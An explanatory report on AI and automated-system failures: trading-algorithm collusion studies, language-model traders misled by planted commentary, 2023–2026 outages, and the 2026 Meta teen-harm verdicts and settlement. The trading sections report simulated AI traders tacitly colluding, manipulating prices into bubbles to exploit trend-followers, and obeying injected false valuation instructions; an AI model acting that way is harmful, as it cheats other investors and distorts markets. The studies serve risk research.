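In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial commentator Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", arguing that there can be no secret agreement without an agreement and no wrongdoing without intent. This is a serious legal point, since courts normally look for communication or a shared plan. It has much less force as economics, because an investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whether or not the traders intended it. In the RealPage case, the government could at least point to a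 supplier that collected private data. With independent trading programs, there might be nothing similar to find.

The simplicity of the simulations is a better reason for caution. Every informed trader used the same algorithm with identical settings, and real trading firms use far more sophisticated methods. Dou and colleagues accept that a better algorithm could break up the kind of collusion that comes from faulty learning. They argue that no trader would want one, because competitors would copy it and everyone's profits would disappear. This seems doubtful, because a firm that improves its algorithm makes money until the others catch up, and trading firms have competed this way for decades.

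They describe their results as a proof of concept. The technology is in use, since the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. But nobody has shown that real trading programs collude as the simulated ones did.

### Traders that plan ahead

The Q-learning traders in the 2025 study reacted to recent prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gave them planning modules, which let them consider how a trade would affect later prices and profits. The market also included investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

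The planning traders learned to exploit the trend-followers. They bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above the asset's value, which attracted the trend-followers. Then the planning traders all sold to them, and the price collapsed. They could also do the reverse, driving the price too low and then buying.

Cooperation of this kind is harder than trading cautiously. Once the price is far too high, each trader has an incentive to sell before the others do. If the bubble never grows large, it is difficult to punish a trader who did not cooperate. When trend-following was strong enough, the programs overcame both problems with a chain of price triggers, again without communicating.

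Traders that plan add a new kind of harm by making prices swing. Cautious traders make prices slow to reflect information, but they don't cause crashes. In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) describes bubbles, crash-like reversals and higher volatility. A person who planned the same trades could face charges of market manipulation, but prosecutors would normally have to prove intent.

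Goldstein argues that simulations are a good way to study the problem because theory can't easily handle many learning programs at once and good market data are scarce. He also thinks simulations have an advantage over laboratory experiments on people, since the subjects are the same kind of program that will do the trading. But the simulated market is much simpler than a real one, which has regulators watching for manipulation and large investors ready to bet against an obvious bubble.

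*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarizes a related study with a less alarming result. Depending on the market, learning traders with imperfect information sometimes failed to coordinate, which stabilized prices, and sometimes learned to ride a bubble together.

### Language models misled together

Trading programs can also cause trouble without cooperating, by making the same mistake. For a September 2026 experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) built a market with one asset, a dealer, random traders and traders controlled by a language model. They used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one model at a time. None was among the most capable models by then.

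The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. The researchers varied the share of language-model traders from none to all. They measured the average gap between the price and the true value, and compared it with the gap in a market of only random traders.

When the information was accurate, adding language-model traders made prices more accurate. When they made up the whole market, the average pricing error was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. General market commentary also did little harm.

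The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. When the asset was worth $120, a trader who obeyed would value it at about $92 to $96 and sell it at $100. With only language-model traders in the market, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Haiku traded in the right direction 54% of the time, Gemini 68% and Sonnet 42%, compared with 100% for all three with neutral commentary.

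This is a clear example of a correlated failure, but the test was extreme. Every trader saw the same false claims, accompanied by instructions, in every round. In a real market, some traders would have other sources, and anyone who knew the true value could profit by buying from the rest. The experiment also ran each condition only three times.

Using models from several companies might only partly reduce a bank's risk. Ross and colleagues tested this indirectly with seven models that each responded to 64 market situations. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, and found that the remaining parts moved together, more so for pairs of more capable models. Whether the same company had made both models had no statistically significant effect. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in the remaining parts, because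 the other half was common to all the models.

The researchers conclude that more providers would not solve the main problem, but their evidence is thin. Seven models give only 21 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from using different providers, and they never ran a market that mixed them. Their own theory implies that mixing providers should remove some shared errors. It would not remove errors that come from shared information, which was the source of the error in the experiment with false comments. Similarly, a bank that buys three models but connects them all to one news service has less protection than it may think.

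In the simulations in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders showed human-like biases and produced price bubbles, and changing their prompts changed the size of the bubbles. Firms could use prompts to make their traders more careful, but if many firms use similar prompts, their traders could make similar mistakes.

### The market fall of 5 August 2024

On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell 12.4%, its worst day since 1987, and the S&P 500 lost 3%. The Nikkei rose 10.2% the next day. Some commentators blamed algorithms, partly because prices fell and recovered so quickly.

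Investors also had ordinary reasons to sell. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates on 31 July, and on 2 August the United States published weak employment figures. Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets elsewhere. When the yen rose, their debts became more expensive to repay, and to pay them down they sold assets. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put most emphasis on this kind of borrowing.

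Automatic selling probably made the fall worse. Some funds adjust their holdings to keep their expected risk constant. If a fund holds $100 million of shares when volatility is 10% and volatility rises to 20%, it has to sell $50 million to return to its original risk. Other funds sell because prices have started to fall. When many funds sell in these ways, their sales can trigger more sales, as happened with portfolio insurance in 1987. Most of these strategies follow rules that a fund manager could apply with a spreadsheet.

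The VIX, a signal that such funds use, was also misleading. It is an index of how much investors expect US shares to move, calculated from option prices. It jumped above 65 before US markets opened, a level it had otherwise reached only in the crises of 2008 and 2020, and fell back below 40 by the end of the day. BIS researchers later found that much of the jump came from dealers quoting wider gaps between buying and selling prices for options that hardly anyone was trading. A program that treated the VIX as a direct measure of fear would have overestimated the panic.

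The dispute is therefore about how much the algorithms added to a fall that had other causes. Researchers studying the 2010 flash crash had a record of every trade in the main futures contract and the accounts involved. The public data for August 2024 do not show which orders came from fixed rules, learned models or people. Nothing in the data shows that learned models caused the fall, and the known mechanisms are enough to explain it.

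### Warnings about the next crisis

Official warnings have become stronger as firms experiment with AI agents. On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could respond identically to a shock and cause a "market meltdown" (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). This was a forecast, and three months earlier the Bank's own committee had found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading decisions.

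The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had made a similar argument in October 2024. It found that exchange-traded funds that used AI to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. These observations cover a small group of funds, and the IMF's concern that AI could cause faster and larger price falls in a crisis was again a prediction.

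The closest real precedent is from August 2007. One or more large funds that chose shares with statistical models had to sell quickly, and the falling prices caused losses at other funds that had similar holdings but no formal connection with the sellers. Aldridge and Krawciw treat this as the human equivalent of what AI traders might do, since people had designed the strategies. They also describe a more recent case of forced selling at a $45 billion fund, where people also chose the investments.

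Firms may not be well prepared. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. The true number may be higher, because a company can have good controls without mentioning them in a regulatory filing.

### How learned trading can steady markets

Learned trading should usually stabilize markets, because a program that spots a mistaken price and trades on it moves the price towards its proper value. This happened in the experiment by Ross and colleagues when the information was accurate.

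Evidence from real markets supports this. When the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in stages in 2003, algorithmic trading increased and the cost of trading large companies' shares fell. The IMF found that since 2017, the first 15 seconds of share trading after the US central bank publishes its meeting minutes have become a better guide to prices 15 minutes later. A likely explanation is that programs can read a long document almost instantly. Other investors benefit when prices reach the right level sooner.

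Most of this evidence comes from ordinary trading days. Research reviewed in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found that high-frequency traders supply liquidity in calm markets but withdraw it under stress. The paper's own model implies that the level of AI trading that makes prices most accurate is higher than the level that makes markets least fragile. Meng and Chen tested the model only in simulations, so it doesn't show whether real markets are above or below those levels. It does explain how both sides could be right, since AI traders could improve prices slightly every day and still add to tail risk.

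## Failures in infrastructure and shared software, 2023 to 2026

Trading programs place their own orders, but the operators of power grids, water systems and phone networks mostly use learned models to make forecasts and advise staff, while people and older rule-based software control the equipment. Few recorded failures in these industries involve a learned model in direct control, and none of the large, well-documented ones does.

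### What learned models do in infrastructure

A grid operator has to keep supply and demand equal every second. Britain's National Energy System Operator uses machine learning to forecast solar output, using satellite images of clouds, and the forecasts help it decide how much other generation to keep in reserve. If solar output falls 1,000 megawatts short of the forecast for an hour, and replacement power costs £100 more per megawatt-hour, the error costs £100,000, but nobody loses power as long as the reserve is large enough. The relays that disconnect an overloaded line still follow fixed settings.

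Water companies use learned models to detect leaks by sound and predict which pipes will burst. Some treatment plants let a model adjust how much air they pump into sewage, within limits set by engineers. Telecoms companies have probably gone furthest towards direct control, with software that tilts antennas or switches off radio equipment when few people are using it. Google has let a learned model run the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, but a local control system first checks each instruction against fixed limits.

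Regulators want to keep such limits. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in several other countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions and to keep people responsible for the outcome. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

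The big failures of recent years had more ordinary causes. In February 2024 AT&T added a misconfigured piece of equipment to its US mobile network, and the network failed for about 12 hours. The Federal Communications Commission found that the outage blocked more than 92 million calls and over 25,000 attempts to reach the emergency number 911. Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025 after rising voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another, according to investigators for Europe's grid operators.

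Atherton classed 18 of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 as involving physical systems. These include robotaxis, delivery robots, unmanned boats and a public warning system, but no grid, water supply or phone network. Their absence is only weak evidence that learned models are safe in such infrastructure, because utilities rarely publicize small faults and a model that only makes forecasts has few chances to cause a blackout by itself.

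### The 2003 blackout

Software that only gives people information can still contribute to a disaster. At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a coding error stopped the rule-based alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The operators got no warning that it had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. At 2:32 p.m. a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly cut out, and FirstEnergy had no record of the interruption.

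Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the area's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. Each loss forced more current through the remaining lines. Another major line shut off at 4:05 p.m., and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power.

A joint US and Canadian investigation estimated that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. It also found that the operators might have prevented the wider collapse by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much. US grid reliability standards, which had been voluntary, became mandatory in 2007.

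### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Earthquake warning is an exception to the rule that people make the final decision, because nobody has time to approve an alert. Google's system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak wave, followed by a slower, more destructive one. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that when a stationary phone detects the first wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server combines signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, and tries to warn people before the second wave arrives.

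If the server predicts strong shaking, it sends a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. For light shaking it sends a "Be Aware" alert, which does not override that setting. The system is best described as mixed, because engineers wrote the procedure and have tuned its estimates with data from past earthquakes.

At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The scale is logarithmic, and the energy released rises like this:

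energy ratio = 10^(1.5 × difference in magnitude)

Even the estimate of 4.9 was therefore too low by a factor of about 22,000 in energy.

The system sent the urgent alert to 469 people, although ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received it, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. Another half a million received the quieter alert, which would not have woken most people. The system also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day, sending 8,158 urgent alerts and just under four million quieter ones.

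Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithms. Part of the difficulty is that a long fault takes time to break, more than a minute in this case, so the first few seconds of a huge earthquake can look like those of a much smaller one. Waiting for more data improves the estimate but reduces the warning time. This explains a low first estimate well, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the system's estimates apparently never reached magnitude 5.

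Evidence from a much smaller network, run through an app named EQN, also suggests that phones could detect the danger in time. The network had 53 phones monitoring within 100 km of the epicentre. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that the network detected the earthquake 12.1 seconds after it began, using signals from 20 of those phones. But the app had only 33,000 users in Turkey, while Android ran on more than 70% of the country's phones.

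Google later changed its algorithm and ran the new version on data from the first earthquake. It generated 10 million urgent alerts and 67 million quieter ones. This shows that the old algorithm was the main problem, but the test favors the new one because the engineers already knew how large the earthquake had been.

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 was a fairer test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million users. Still, that earthquake released only about 1/250 as much energy as the one in 2023. Myanmar's large earthquake of 2025 would be a closer comparison. The BBC asked how the system had performed there but had received no reply when it published its article.

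Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a warning system performs in a large earthquake. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the Android system's first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. With that many earthquakes, the median would barely change if the system got the largest one completely wrong. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) notes that large earthquakes close to big cities are rare, so it is uncertain how well any warning system will perform in one.

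The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. No one knows how many of them a proper warning would have saved, since those closest to the epicentre would have had the least time and many were asleep in buildings that collapsed. The failure may have left people no worse off than if there had been no system at all. It would have done harm if officials had put off building a public system because they were relying on Google's, a worry raised by Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the US Pacific Northwest. Google calls its alerts a supplement to national systems. It told the BBC in 2023 that they had "performed well", and took more than two years to publish the details of what went wrong.

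### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors Windows computers from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. In February 2024 the company added a feature for detecting a certain kind of attack. The feature's definition listed 21 input values, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because none of the detection rules used the twenty-first value.

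At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file for its Falcon security software containing a rule that used a value missing from Falcon's list. When Falcon tried to read the value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The program that checked such files before release approved this one because it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 values would be available. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once, without trying it on a small group first.

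The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they restarted, often before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. On encrypted machines, they sometimes had to type a 48-digit key first. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. At 15 minutes each, repairing them would have taken about 2.1 million hours.

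The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It identified which of them were affected and modelled the direct losses in each industry. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, leaving $4.3 billion to $4.9 billion uninsured. CyberCube, another modelling firm, worked from insurance policies and estimated that insurers worldwide would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. The two estimates of insured losses overlap, but they cover different groups of companies.

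Insurance covered so little because policies often exclude the first hours of an outage and cap the payment. Suppose a company loses $1 million an hour for 24 hours, and its policy has a 10-hour waiting period and a $10 million limit. The insurer pays $10 million, and the company bears the other $14 million.

Parametrix estimated that six airlines lost $860 million in total. Delta Air Lines alone reported losing about $500 million and cancelling around 7,000 flights, so the estimate for airlines is at least plausible. Some of the revenue Delta lost went to airlines that carried its passengers instead. The $5.4 billion figure leaves out small businesses, public bodies and companies based abroad, as well as the time lost by stranded passengers and by patients whose operations were postponed.

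The learned models in CrowdStrike's Falcon, which the company advertises as an AI product, played no part in the July 2024 outage. The faulty file held detection rules, and ordinary code read them. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers delay installing them. Delta sued the company, which denies responsibility for how long the airline's disruption lasted.

### The US outages of November 2026

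Two years later, a series of outages in the United States raised the question of whether AI could cause failures in software that did not contain AI. Five large organizations had problems within six days.

| Organization | Date in November | What failed | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 to 13 | Email and other office services | A defect from a July fix, a surge in traffic and missing capacity |
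| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 | Air traffic communications | Router work that flooded the network with data |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Online banking and payments | A software bug in a hardware system on its premises |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 | Internal network for classified information | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| Apple | 17 | App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update |

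The Washington Sun soon reported another explanation for the failures at the banks and the NSA. It quoted three unnamed people who said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried security patches were to blame. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes their account, in which banks and agencies were using AI models to search their own software for flaws. They knew that attackers had similar tools, so they rushed to install many patches at once, and the work temporarily overwhelmed their systems.

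Some people have supported this account openly. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). On 24 November, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had also blamed AI-related security patching, which is the clearest public statement from a bank.

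The organizations' own statements are less specific. The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during maintenance and did not mention flaws found by AI. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that Chase's spokesman blamed a bug. Neither statement confirms the patching account, but both are compatible with it, since installing patches is maintenance and a patch can contain a bug.

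Trump administration officials put more emphasis on old equipment. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said organizations were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress on 18 November that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the outages had different causes, according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026).

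The patching explanation fits the other outages less well. In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a defect that had been in its servers since July, and one of its executives denied that AI tools had caused the problem. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers were not responding. The aviation agency's outage began while a contractor was installing a router in Arkansas, part of a project to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and disrupted 17 of the agency's 22 regional control centres. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights after the agency halted departures nationwide, though the agency disputes that it caused all of them.

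*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that no federal agency had published an investigation of the outages as a group by late November. A federal board that reviewed serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and none of its three completed reviews concerned an accident. Two bills would create a replacement, but both will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027. *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, as complaining that "no one has fully explained anything".

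On this evidence, hurried patching probably contributed to the failures at the banks and perhaps at the NSA, but there is little reason to think it caused the whole series. Having more patches does make accidents more likely. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage in a month would rise from 1.7% to 13%. That assumes companies test each fix as carefully as before, which is hard with eight times as many. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

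Specialists disagree about whether this was a mistake. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that people were approving patches without seeing which other systems the patches would affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance saw the outages as an unavoidable stage, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. The right comparison is with what would have happened if the banks had patched more slowly, including the chance of a serious break-in.

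The failures were apparently in ordinary banking and network software, although a frontier model found some of the flaws. Unless an investigation shows otherwise, these were deployment errors in rule-based systems.

### How failures pass between systems

Chase's bug affected customers of other banks. A transfer between two banks needs both of them to respond, so Bank of America and Citigroup customers had trouble when dealing with Chase. Payments through Zelle, a transfer service owned by several large banks, were also slow for some people, although Zelle's own network was working. Chase said this was not a systemic problem, because the delays affected only transactions that involved Chase.

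A failure can also pass between systems with no electronic connection. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

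Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive five. During a power cut they receive 25. The queue then grows by five cars a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point will wait seven and a half minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. The staff have spare capacity on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes the cars all need help at once. Waymo has since changed its software so that cars take account of a power cut and cross more decisively.

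Manual fallback, in which people take over when software fails, works better if they don't need the failed system to do the job. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the electricity companies restored it within hours by sending staff to close switches by hand. FirstEnergy's operators could also have acted by hand in 2003, but they didn't know they needed to. During the CrowdStrike outage, many hospitals went back to paper records, which kept them open but slowed them down.

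It costs money to keep people trained for work that a computer normally does. Suppose an outage would cost a company $1 million, and a manual fallback that handles 40% of the work would reduce the loss to $600,000. If the fallback costs $100,000 a year, it pays for itself only if outages happen at least once every four years. But if each outage also costs the company's customers $1 million, and the fallback reduces their losses by 40%, society benefits from it as long as outages happen at least once every eight years. A company that expects one every six years would save money by getting rid of the fallback.

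## The Meta verdicts and settlement of 2026

A company has more reason to care about other people's losses if those people can sue. In March 2026, two US juries found against Meta within two days of each other, and by the end of August it had agreed to pay the states more than $12 billion.

### From the first verdicts to the settlement

On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. The case concerned Meta's failure to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

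The next day a Los Angeles jury decided the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Meta's share was therefore $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

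Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar lawsuits are worth. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The judge also denied the companies a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

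On 6 August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The order also limits accounts of people under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

Later that month, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, as part of a case brought by a much larger group of states. Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week, and the judge approved the agreement the same day. Florida refused to join the settlement and said it would go to trial.

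A second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict. Meta settled with an 18-year-old plaintiff during jury selection in late October, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). On 2 November, Snap settled with her and with a 16-year-old girl, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

### What Meta agreed to pay

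The other parties to the August settlement are 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). The amounts below come from the court papers, which PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes in detail.

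| Payment | $ million |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments of about $1,166 million | 11,657 |
| States' legal costs | 75 |
| Separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' data | 459 |
| **Guaranteed total** | **12,191** |
| Ten conditional instalments of about $502 million | 5,024 |
| **Maximum** | **17,215** |

News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. The $16.68 billion figure covers only the two sets of instalments, while New Jersey announced a maximum of $17.1 billion. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that Meta's figure of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas. Including Texas also brings the number of states to 48.

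The first guaranteed instalment was due by 26 September 2026, and the other nine are due one each January from 2027 to 2035. Because money paid later is worth less today, the guaranteed payments were worth about $10.2 billion when Meta settled, assuming an interest rate of 5%. This may partly explain why Meta's accounts show a charge of only $9.89 billion.

Meta owes the conditional instalments only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits on teenagers' use and the most profitable of them also face comparable payments. Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join, although their joining could cost it another $5 billion. It would presumably rather pay than lose teenagers to competitors without such limits.

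### What has to change in the apps

| Feature | Requirement for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours in total across Instagram and Facebook |
| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Long sessions | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Ranking | An option to use a chronological feed of accounts the user follows |
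| Comparison with others | No like counts by default, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Age checks | Outside tools may mistake at most 3% of users aged 13 to 15, and 10% of those aged 16 and 17, for adults |

Only a parent can loosen the daily limit. Messages and videos at least 22 minutes long don't count towards it. If the three competitors adopt equivalent rules, the limit falls to one hour per app and the night block starts at 10 p.m.

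The settlement leaves endless scrolling in place, one of the omissions named by Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The ranked feed also remains the default. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, think the deal could leave Meta's main recommendation business largely intact. In the 2020 election trial, users spent much less time on the apps after researchers switched them to a chronological feed, but under the settlement teenagers or their parents have to choose that feed themselves.

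Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 to introduce the methods for detecting users under 13, so it is too early to measure any benefit. An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the changes. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants "effectiveness obligations" and independent measurement of the harm young people experience. Without them, Meta could introduce every required feature and still leave teenagers no better off.

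### Blaming design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore sued over how the apps work. In their 2023 complaint, the states blamed ranking, endless scrolling, notifications, like counts and appearance-altering filters. They also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. According to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, the plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles case blamed endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages.

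Suppose a 14-year-old girl watches cooking videos until 3 a.m. because the app always shows her another. None of the videos is objectionable, so any complaint must be about the app's design. If she sees one video that teaches her to starve herself, the complaint is about content. Ranking is harder to classify, because a learned model might show her twenty dieting posts in a row, each harmless by itself. In the settlement, Meta committed to interrupting repeated exposure to such posts.

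The case concerned mixed systems, because notifications and endless scrolling, unlike ranking, can work entirely by fixed rules. The states accused Meta of designing its apps to maximize the time young people spent on them at the expense of their health, so their case was essentially about a proxy objective.

They also accused Meta of hiding what it knew. Béjar testified that internal studies had found harmful experiences to be much more common among young users than Meta publicly acknowledged, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. The states' lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app. They said he had promoted it publicly even though few teenagers used it.

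This evidence mattered because a deception claim depends mainly on whether a company misled people, so the states could win without proving that a feed had made any particular teenager ill.

### Objections about speech and causation

Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. After the Los Angeles verdict, it said teenage mental health was "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and not a social media site.

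Some of Meta's usual critics also objected. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns people against celebrating the verdicts. Opponents of such lawsuits argue that endless scrolling does harm only because of what people scroll through, so a claim about design is really a claim about speech. Companies afraid of being sued might remove lawful posts or keep young people out. Age checks also affect adults, because under the settlement Meta must apply most of the teenage restrictions to new users who say they are adults if it has not assessed their age within 14 days.

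The plaintiffs reply that they are challenging the companies' own conduct, and some courts have agreed. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta. In August a federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. The plaintiffs' argument is persuasive for night-time notifications, which can wake a child whatever they say, but less so for ranking, because a court may have to consider which posts the model chose and what those posts said.

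The dispute over causation is partly about how an average effect across users relates to the harm to one plaintiff. If social media raised the share of teenagers with depression from 8.2% to 9.6%, as an average effect like that in the 2018 Facebook trial would imply, about one in seven of the depressed teenagers (1.4 ÷ 9.6) would be depressed because of it. It might also have made some of the others' depression worse, but these averages alone would not show that it had probably caused a particular teenager's depression.

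Jurors in Kaley's case heard evidence about her own life and had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, not whether it was the sole cause. The verdict could therefore be right even if the average effect is small, so it is poor evidence about the average user.

### What the sums measure

Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that settlements involve compromises on both sides. Suppose a company faces a 25% chance of a $60 billion penalty, and a trial would cost it another $1 billion. Its expected cost is $16 billion, so it gains by settling for anything less. If the states agree about the odds and would spend $200 million on the trial, they gain by settling for anything above $14.8 billion. The range between these two figures would be the same whether the true harm was $5 billion or $100 billion, unless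 the harm affected the odds or the size of the penalty.

The sums in the Meta cases came about in quite different ways:

| Sum | How it arose |
|---|---|
| $375 million, New Mexico penalties | 75,000 violations at $5,000 each |
| $3 million, Los Angeles compensation | Jurors' valuation of one woman's harm |
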